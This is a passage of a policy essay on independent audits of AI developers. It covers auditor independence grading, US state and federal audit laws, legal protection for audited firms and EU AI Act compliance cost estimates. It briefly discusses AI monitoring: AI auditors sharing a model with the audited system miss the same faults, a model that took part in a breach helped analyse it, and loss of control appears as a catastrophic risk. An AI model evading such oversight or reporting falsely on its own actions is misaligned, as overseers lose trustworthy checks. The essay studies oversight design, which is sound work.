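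For the CV tool, random assignment with repeat tests seems best, because the tests are cheap and many firms could learn to do them. For frontier developers, the most practical first step is probably to pay assessors from a common fund and give a public body the right to inspect their working papers. Random assignment could follow once there are enough assessors.

### The shortage of auditors

All these remedies need qualified people. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the Illinois AI safety law describes a profession "that does not exist". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) finds AI assurance in Britain fragmented and largely ad hoc. Imperial College London researchers report that skills gaps, unclear regulatory guidance and a lack of long-term funding limit the supply in defence and security, where mistakes can be especially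 serious.

Britain has tried to build the profession before making audits compulsory. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting firms. It began with more modest steps, promising a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills an assessor needs and an £11 million fund for new methods. Starting with these steps makes sense, because a certificate is of little use until people agree what its holder should know. But a voluntary code doesn't change who hires the auditor, and without compulsory audits there may be too little work to attract people. A government that wants more auditors could announce an audit requirement several years ahead, so that audit firms know they will have customers.

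The shortage also makes it tempting to let companies audit themselves. Most of the audits in the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed had no external, independent auditor. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, and developers took part in 47%. The review links this to access, since insiders already have the data and model that an outsider would have to request. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method rather than apply an existing one, so the figures reflect researchers' proposals more than companies' practice. They still suggest that many people designing AI audits don't treat an outside auditor as essential.

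### Reporting independence by degree

Independence alone doesn't make an assessment useful. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as too narrow to change what employers do. An earlier report, CDT (2025), recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined, and that the degree of independence match the purpose of the assessment. A company looking for faults to fix may do well with its own staff, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a sale needs an outsider.

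Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading each of three aspects of independence from 0 to 3. The scale is for AI agents, which may now be the subject of an audit, the auditor or both.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | How hard the evidence is to alter |
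|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's operators, who review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so later changes show |
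| 3 | Someone that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component | Records made in secure hardware, so the provider can't invent them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone seeking an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weak point. Even a regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it used the company's model to read the company's unverified logs.

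An auditing agent that shares technology with the agent it audits may miss the same problems, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander count auditors whose mistakes are correlated as fewer independent auditors, using the correction that survey statisticians make for similar trials. They cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. METR's inquiry at OpenAI had this weakness because one of the models that analysed the transcripts had also taken part in the breach.

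The paper estimates how much each aspect matters. An outside firm that uses the auditee's own model family on tamper-evident records reports only 8.9% of the faults that the auditee missed, for the type of fault it handles worst. An internal team with different technology and the best evidence reports 51.6%. The researchers chose the main inputs to the paper's model themselves, so these results don't show that internal teams are better in practice. But the overall grade can be misleading, because the internal team gets a 1 and still reports more faults in the paper's model than an auditor with 2 for everything, which reports 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

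The first column needs more work because it combines who chooses the auditor with who pays it. METR's work at Anthropic doesn't fit any grade, since METR takes no fee but depends on the company's invitation. The paper gives notified bodies the top grade for control, although manufacturers usually choose and pay them. TÜV Rheinland would therefore have received a 3 for its work at PIP, although it fit the scale's definition of a 2. Separate entries for who chose the auditor, who paid it and who could end its access would prevent this mistake and be just as easy to publish.

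## When an audit is compulsory and what passing it gives the company

In 2026 Illinois ordered companies to have an audit without settling who is competent to carry it out, while California approved a class of auditors but left companies free to ignore them. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would combine the two approaches. The three schemes differ in whether a company must have an audit, who may do it, what the auditor has to decide, and what legal benefit a good result brings.

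| | Is an audit compulsory? | Who may do it | What the auditor decides | What a pass gives the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | A competent firm with no financial interest in the company | Whether the company has substantially complied with the Act | No special protection |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Anyone until 2029, then registered auditors | Depends on the standard used | Evidence in a lawsuit |
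| FRONTIER Act bill, large developers | Yes, yearly | A competent firm with no financial interest in the company | Whether the company has substantially complied with its own safety framework | No special protection |
| FRONTIER Act bill, very large developers | Yes, with a report at least every six months | A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) | Whether the company does enough to reduce catastrophic risk | No special protection, though the IVO gets immunity |

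### Which companies need an audit

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the thresholds, whichever is later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110–0 in the state's House and 52–5 in its Senate. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

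California legislators have tried several times to require audits of AI. According to a July 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly, an early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, included a yearly outside audit, as did an early version of a law on companion chatbots, but legislators removed both audits. Business groups opposing another bill described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures and rules of professional conduct. The analysis concludes that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit, so California began building one. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party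 audits*.

Illinois has the better order, in part because its law gives audit firms about 18 months' notice that they will have customers. The first audits in Illinois may be poor, but California could end up with approved auditors whom nobody has to hire.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bipartisan bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It uses the same computing threshold as Illinois, then classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and very large developers would also need continuing assessment by an IVO. A well-funded company with few sales could therefore be exempt from the Illinois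 audit but still need the federal one.

The bill's prospects are uncertain, although OpenAI backs it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In September it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By the middle of that month, none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a Senate AI safety bill had also stalled. If the House bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

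If the bill passed as written, it would probably end the Illinois audit requirement before it began. States could no longer impose their own duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. California's voluntary scheme might survive, since it places no duty on developers. Illinois has prepared for a less drastic outcome, in which a developer can satisfy the state by complying with a federal law it considers substantially equivalent.

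None of these measures would require an audit of the CV-screening tool, because its vendor has not trained any model near the computing threshold. The federal bill would still let states regulate how employers use such tools, so New York City could keep its bias audits.

### Who may do the audit

In Illinois the developer picks its auditor from firms with "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. These rules exclude an audit firm that owns shares in its client, but the auditor still has a reason to want next year's contract. Latham & Watkins expect the requirements to reduce the number of eligible auditors, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI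 safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, treat auditors differently. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an IVO. The enacted text, from the California State Assembly, requires the agency to consider applicants' technical staff, their methods for measuring risk and their independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misrepresentation or lapses in cybersecurity. IVOs can charge market rates. The designation is an optional mark of expertise, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

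AB 1405 imposes requirements on auditors, but not on the companies they audit. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a laboratory that only measures how often a model gives dangerous answers probably won't have to register.

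The legislature weakened AB 1405's rules on auditors moving to and from the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from working for an auditee for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before it. The final law bans auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with the auditee while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans relationships likely to impair independence, but an auditor could still apply for a job with the auditee as soon as the audit ends. Accountants can be exempt from some of the law's independence and reporting rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

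The federal bill is stricter about IVOs. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them, and each applicant would have to submit its tests, methods, staff qualifications and plan for keeping up with new models. It would also have to show independence from the AI industry as a whole, which is harder than showing independence from one client. This requirement could exclude a non-profit whose donors own shares in AI companies, depending on how the Under Secretary interprets it. The bill doesn't require a licence for the yearly compliance audit, and its rules for that audit closely follow those of Illinois.

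An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. This rule gives IVOs a reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

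### What the auditor can see and who reads the report

An Illinois auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without adequate notes will struggle to show later how it reached its conclusion, and nobody will be able to check its work.

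The federal bill allows the same restrictions in the compliance audit but is stricter about restrictions on IVOs. Security rules for IVOs would have to be reasonable and narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access, and both sides would keep the supporting material for at least five years. The assessment would also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

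In Illinois, the auditor's report has to:

- state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act;
- explain any material deviations and recommend improvements;
- assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- describe the audit's methods, the evidence reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

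The company therefore controls the first public account of its own audit. An IVO under the federal bill would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so officials could compare the original with the published version. If a federal or participating state official thought the developer had removed too much, the Under Secretary would have to review the redactions within 30 days. Investigators could use that review to uncover an unjustified omission, but the bill doesn't say plainly what happens after the Under Secretary finds one.

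### Compliance with a framework and adequacy of the framework

"Substantially complied" gives the Illinois auditor a lot of discretion. A developer that published one report two days late has probably complied substantially, and one that released a model without any of the tests it had promised has not. The judgement is harder if a developer ran 38 of 40 promised tests and one of the missing two concerned biological weapons. The number of completed tests favours a pass, but the possible harm might favour a fail. The auditor has to describe material deviations whether the developer passes or fails, so that description deserves more weight than the overall conclusion.

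A more serious weakness is that the developer writes much of the criteria it is audited against. The Act requires the company to publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how it identifies catastrophic risks, when it considers a model dangerous and what it does then. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers help with weapons, serious crimes committed by AI without human oversight, and escape from human control. Within that definition, the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. An auditor can confirm that the company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was any good, much as auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act accepted platforms' own definitions.

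The federal bill's compliance audit has the same limitation to a lesser degree, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The federal auditor would check only compliance with the framework, whereas the Illinois audit also covers the developer's other duties under the Act, such as reporting serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $5 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. No existing test could reliably distinguish those two probabilities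 for an event that has never happened. The comparison also weighs benefits to the company and its customers against harm to people who may not benefit.

This question is still the right one to ask, because a company can comply fully with a plan that is too weak to protect anyone. It would be easier to answer if the Under Secretary turned it into narrower criteria, such as how long skilled attackers need to get past a model's safeguards.

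Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the bill but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The point about records is a good one, because an assessor who comes every six months and arrives after a decision needs to know what the staff knew when they made it. If nothing has gone wrong since a risky release, staff may remember it as less risky than it seemed at the time.

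### What happens after a bad report

An unfavourable audit in Illinois is not an offence in itself, but the attorney general can use it to decide what to investigate. Breaking the Act can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count failure to have the audit done as a violation. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit rule covers, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

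The federal bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. However, a very large developer could often carry on despite a bad assessment. It would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The bill penalises a developer for refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting its response, but not directly for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary could write rules that make repairs compulsory in some circumstances.

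If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. After a fuller finding, the Secretary could suspend them for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison. Neither these powers nor the ordinary penalties cover a model that fails the IVO's test without posing an imminent risk. Congress could close that gap by requiring the company to make the repairs the IVO calls for or persuade the Under Secretary that they are unnecessary.

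### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's position on outside assessment has changed quickly. In 2024 it favoured developing a testing regime gradually, through trials involving industry, government and academia. In June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, Dario Amodei argued for compulsory third-party tests of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that did badly.

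Under a policy framework that Anthropic released with the essay, the evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report, saying whether the redactions were appropriate and where it disagreed. It could generally write what it liked, as long as it protected confidential information. This would give the public a more independent account than the Illinois law does. The framework also suggested exploring licences for evaluators and paying them from government or pooled funds.

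The bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October was more cautious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act without going to court first, and the developer could generally go to court only after a final order. Requiring the government to go to court first protects companies better against a mistaken or political order, but could delay action by days in an emergency. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording the company conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

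In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went beyond both bills by proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A compulsory wait would change the purpose of an audit, because evaluators would have time to finish before the company takes the next step. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO reports on a company that is free to continue unless the government stops it.

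Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small rival. That objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI.

### From regulatory markets to SB 813

Neither Illinois nor the federal bill offers developers a legal reward for passing an audit, but the original version of SB 813 did. That version drew on the idea of regulatory markets, which Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy regulatory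 services from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the results.

SB 813, a California bill, originally offered developers legal protection for voluntary certification. According to State Assembly digests of its successive versions, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have needed evidence to overturn that presumption.

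This was an important change from Clark and Hadfield's scheme, which required companies to join and so didn't need to reward them. California's companies could have stayed out, and the presumption was meant to attract them.

Legislators dropped the presumption when they replaced the private certifiers with a state commission and IVOs, and later dropped the commission too. A clause added in July 2026 remains. In lawsuits that blame an AI system for causing harm, it makes the fact that an audit took place, under a standard identified through SB 813, "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". US courts already tend to treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it, so the clause probably changes little. It covers failed audits as well as passed ones, so if a developer failed its audit and released the model anyway, the victim's lawyers might quote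 the report.

### Whether a pass should bring legal protection

The case for legal protection is strongest when audits are voluntary. An honest audit creates a written list of the company's faults, which a victim's lawyer may later obtain. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then kept the results private, probably for a similar reason. Legal protection compensates the company for that risk. Suppose a developer faces a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit, an expected loss of $10 million. A certificate that halved that chance would be worth $5 million a year, which might pay for a thorough audit.

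Supporters also hope that competition among verifiers would improve their methods. A private verifier can quickly adopt a better test and sell it to clients, whereas a legislature can take years to amend a technical rule. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that supported SB 813, similarly argued for keeping technical requirements out of the statute so that experts could update them.

But the $5 million also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient verifier. The certificate protects them equally well however strict the verifier was, so verifiers could compete by lowering their standards. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this danger is real when companies choose their auditors. Clark and Hadfield propose that the government judge private regulators by their results, which could work for frequent events, such as accidents involving driverless cars, but works badly for catastrophes.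 If a lenient verifier's clients together had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the verifier would still have a clean record after five years about 95% of the time, compared with 99.5% for a strict verifier whose clients had a 0.1% chance. A catastrophe might do enormous damage before the government could tell the two apart.

Legal protection for companies that pass an audit also weakens the claims of people who had no say in the arrangement. If criminals used an AI model to attack a hospital and patients died, most of the evidence about whether the developer was careless would be in the developer's own files. The families would normally have to prove carelessness, so a presumption of reasonable care that they could overturn might make only a modest difference, depending on how much evidence the court demanded. Full immunity would prevent them from recovering anything from the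 developer. In a medical device case, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state damages claims over the safety of a heart catheter because federal regulators had approved it through their most demanding procedure. In that case, at least, a public agency had reviewed the device, rather than a private firm hired by the manufacturer.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives immunity to the IVO rather than the developer. After a catastrophe, victims could still sue the developer under existing law, but they could sue the IVO that had assessed its model only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. They would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small non-profit might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage, or be unable to buy insurance. Still, the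 bill goes too far, because a grossly careless IVO would owe victims nothing. A cap on damages would keep the work insurable while leaving the IVO at risk of losing money as well as its licence.

For frontier developers, an audit mandate removes the best argument for protecting companies that pass from victims' claims, because a company doesn't need a reward for doing what the law already requires. Where audits remain voluntary, a government could offer a smaller benefit, such as a lower fine. A vendor that had its CV-screening tool audited, published the result and repaired the faults might be fined less if a regulator later found discrimination. It should lose that benefit if it misled the auditor or sold a different version, and rejected applicants should still be able to sue.

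## What compliance checks cost and who bears the cost

A lower fine will persuade a vendor to get a voluntary audit only if the audit costs less than the vendor expects to save. That is hard to judge from experience, because most published prices for AI audits are forecasts. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, estimated that an outside assessment of one AI system would cost up to €23,000. A company that also had to set up a quality management system could pay about €330,000. A critic of the AI Act then used the same study to predict a total cost of €31 billion, about 13 times what the study's own assumptions imply.

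### What goes into the cost

| Cost | Example for the CV-screening tool | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The auditor's bill | Whoever hires the auditor |
| Staff time | Engineers answer questions and rerun tests | The company under audit |
| Documentation | Staff rewrite internal notes for an outside reader | The company under audit |
| Delay | The vendor waits for a certificate before selling | The vendor and its would-be customers |
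| Exposure of secrets | Training data or model weights might leak | The vendor, and the public if the model is dangerous |
| The regulator's spending | Officials inspect files and test samples | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy |

Waiting for certification can cost a vendor more than the certification fee. According to Renda and colleagues, France's basic IT security certificate costs about €25,000 to €35,000 and takes around three months. If the CV vendor would otherwise have earned €60,000 a month after expenses, a three-month wait would cost it €180,000. The vendor would lose less if some customers waited for its product, and more if they signed long contracts with a rival.

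The cost of exposing secrets is harder to estimate. If an audit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking model weights worth €2 billion, the expected loss would be €200,000, but there have been too few audits of frontier developers to know whether the real chance is higher or lower.

A regulator's spending depends partly on how much of the checking companies pay for. Self-assessment saves a vendor the notified body's fee but leaves the authorities more to check after the sale. In 2021 the Commission expected each EU country to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the AI Act. It later proposed expanding the AI Office's role, with the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the largest platforms pay for their own supervision through a yearly fee, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income.

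A company that pays for a compliance check may pass the cost on to its customers, and Renda and colleagues assume that developers in a competitive market do so. A vendor with 1,000 customers can recover a €23,000 assessment by charging each of them €23, while a developer of a custom system has only one customer to charge. In New York, the law requires employers to get an audit, but some of them posted the same report as their vendor, so one audit served several companies.

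### The standard cost model

Governments often forecast the burden of a rule with the standard cost model, which originated in the Netherlands. In its simplest form:

total cost = price × time × number of firms × frequency.

Analysts price compliance work at the hourly cost of the staff who do it, then add anything the firm has to buy. Suppose that 2,000 vendors must each file one report a year, which takes 40 hours at €32 an hour. The estimated cost is 32 × 40 × 2,000 × 1, or €2.56 million a year. Errors in these inputs also multiply, so if the report really takes 80 hours and staff cost €64 an hour, the true cost is four times as high.

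Analysts then subtract "business as usual", the work that firms would have done without the law. This takes a lot of judgement, because nobody can observe how much testing a vendor would have done anyway.

The model also assumes that firms comply. It would probably have overestimated spending on New York's bias audits, since so few employers there seem to have published one. But it can also leave out large costs. Renda and colleagues excluded delayed sales, general hassle and outside legal advice. They found that lawyers charged €250 to €1,600 an hour, so 40 hours of advice would cost €10,000 to €64,000, possibly more than the assessment itself.

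### The estimates for the EU AI Act

Renda and colleagues based their estimate on a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement in the planned law would create, estimated how many minutes each would take, and priced staff time at €32 an hour. The Commission used the results but left out two of the five requirements when it estimated the cost to a careful provider.

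| Requirement | Yearly cost per system | Counted by the Commission for a careful provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user pays |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because a careful provider already does this |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 |

After subtracting what companies would spend anyway, Renda and colleagues expected the yearly cost to fall to about €18,600 per system by 2025, while the Commission expected €6,000 to €7,000. The Commission's figure understates the whole burden because it shifts the cost of human oversight to the user without reducing it. Any sensible vendor would check that its product works even without regulation, but fewer would pay outsiders to attack it, and the study's figure for robustness includes that kind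 of security testing.

The €32 wage is also doubtful. It was the EU average for the information and communication sector, and most experts at the study's workshop thought it was too low for AI specialists. Most of the €29,277 is staff pay, so doubling the wage would raise the total to about €53,000.

An outside assessment would add to those compliance costs. Renda and colleagues estimate its cost at €23,000, which covers 49 hours of a notified body's time at €300 to €400 an hour and 150 hours of the vendor's own time to prepare the file. If a product already needs an assessment under another law, combining the two would reduce the cost of the AI part to €16,800. The 150-hour figure came from a study of laptops. Experts also told the researchers that notified bodies seldom if ever did such assessments of individual software products, because they lacked the expertise and feared the legal consequences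 of missing a fault.

A company can instead have its whole quality management system assessed, along with the documents for each product. For a firm with 100 employees, no existing system and one product, the study's figures break down as follows:

| Part | One-off cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up the system and training staff | €81,700–161,700 |
| Setting up information security management | €30,000 |
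| Writing documentation | €13,200–33,200 |
| Outside audits and review | €68,100–105,150 |
| Total | €193,000–330,050 |

Maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. These numbers came mainly from one expert at Philips who knew the medical device industry, though six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered them the most realistic.

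Only about a third of the one-off cost is for outside checks. Under the Act as adopted, the CV vendor can assess itself instead, which would cut its bill to between €125,000 and €225,000. A firm that already has a quality management system would pay much less to adapt it.

### How the total grew to €31 billion

Mueller (2021) predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. His total probably came from Renda and colleagues' study, because that study's highest yearly figures for the EU from 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion.

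Those figures were an intermediate step in the calculation. They show what compliance would cost if the rules applied to every AI system and no company would otherwise have done any of the work. The study's authors objected on both points in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). They had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that many companies already did some of what the law would require. The choice of assumptions makes a large difference even for a single year:

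| Estimate of EU compliance costs in 2025 | Share of AI systems covered | Business as usual subtracted? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure behind Mueller's total | 100% | No | €11.4 billion |
| Renda and colleagues' upper estimate | 10% | Yes | €0.73 billion |
| Commission | 5–15% | Yes | €0.1–0.5 billion |

Under Renda and colleagues' assumptions, the five-year total would be €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments, so the objection to the larger number is sound. If compliance costs 17% of a system's price, investment won't necessarily fall by a similar amount, because that depends on how much more buyers will pay and whether the rules make them more willing to buy.

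The argument about small firms is more balanced. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller estimated that a typical small or mid-sized enterprise that deploys a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that this was too high and that he had probably just added the top one-off cost to the yearly one. But the original study adds the same two costs, and gives €401,450 as the upper first-year cost for a 100-person firm without a quality management system. Mueller's error was to apply this figure to firms that deploy AI. The Act requires providers to have a quality management system, but not an employer that buys the CV tool.

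Commission staff said they left quality management systems out of their main cost estimate because most companies making AI already had one and including the cost would be "misleading", according to WIRED's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up selling hiring software. As Mueller said in the same article, the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. If the share were 30%, Renda and colleagues' estimate for 2025 would triple to about €2.2 billion. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* also criticises the Commission's analysis, so the doubts were not confined to opponents of the law.

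All the totals for 2021 to 2025 cover the wrong years, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. Companies may have spent money preparing, but the Act did not yet require them to pay for a high-risk assessment. The Parliament Magazine still used the €31 billion figure in a headline, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The article also quotes an estimate from DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That matches Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. If the association took its number from that study, it used a global figure that is more than four times the study's figure for the EU.

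### What the Digital Omnibus might save

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed and simplified parts of the AI Act, it estimated that the changes could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It called these estimates initial and did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The European Commission (2025) gives a larger figure of up to €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029, but this covers a wider package that also changes rules on data and cybersecurity.

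The top of the range for savings from the AI changes is close to the €500 million that the Commission once gave as the highest likely compliance cost for 2025. The Commission didn't state in its explanatory note what period the savings cover, so they may be a total for several years. The compliance burden may also have grown, since the European Parliament and Council of the EU described it in the final law as "heavier than expected". But if the Commission underestimated the cost in 2021, its estimate of the savings also deserves some caution.

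The Jacques Delors Centre calls the savings estimates for the digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that new legal uncertainty could outweigh the savings. The objection is reasonable, because the estimates count the money a company saves by skipping a check but don't subtract any harm the check would have prevented. The estimates were also made for the Commission's proposal, and the final law kept some duties that the Commission wanted to drop.

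### California's forecasts

In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency forecast that its draft rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1.1 billion a year over ten years. It then narrowed the rules, so in 2025 its staff cut the first-year forecast to about $1.2 billion.

These totals are a poor guide to the cost of checking AI, since the cybersecurity audits also apply to companies that use no AI. The totals are still forecasts. The rules took effect in January 2026, but the largest businesses don't have to complete their first cybersecurity audit reports until April 2028.

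### What people have actually paid

Data on actual prices is scarce. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their impact ratios but not the auditor's fee, so the city has no public record of what a bias audit costs. The better-documented prices are for other kinds of checks or for only part of the work.

| Check | Observed cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental audit of a factory in Gujarat, old system | About $480 | The whole audit, often too little to do it properly |
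| Conformity assessment of a laptop | About €24,800 | Documents, outside review and testing |
| Dutch baseline IT security assessment | €40,000 on average | The certification |
| METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach | About $400,000 | AI credits for analysing transcripts, without staff pay |

Running tests on a frontier model can be fairly cheap. In 2025 a Princeton-led research group reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents across nine models and nine benchmarks. METR spent ten times as much on its inquiry, mainly to have AI agents read and interpret very long records.

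Staff time is the other large expense. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. If each person-week cost $10,000 in pay and overheads, the work would have cost $275,000, excluding computing and Anthropic's own staff time. METR charged Anthropic nothing, so METR's donors paid for its side of the work. Free audits for a company worth billions are an odd use of charity, although they keep the auditor from depending on the company's fees.

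### Why small firms pay proportionally more

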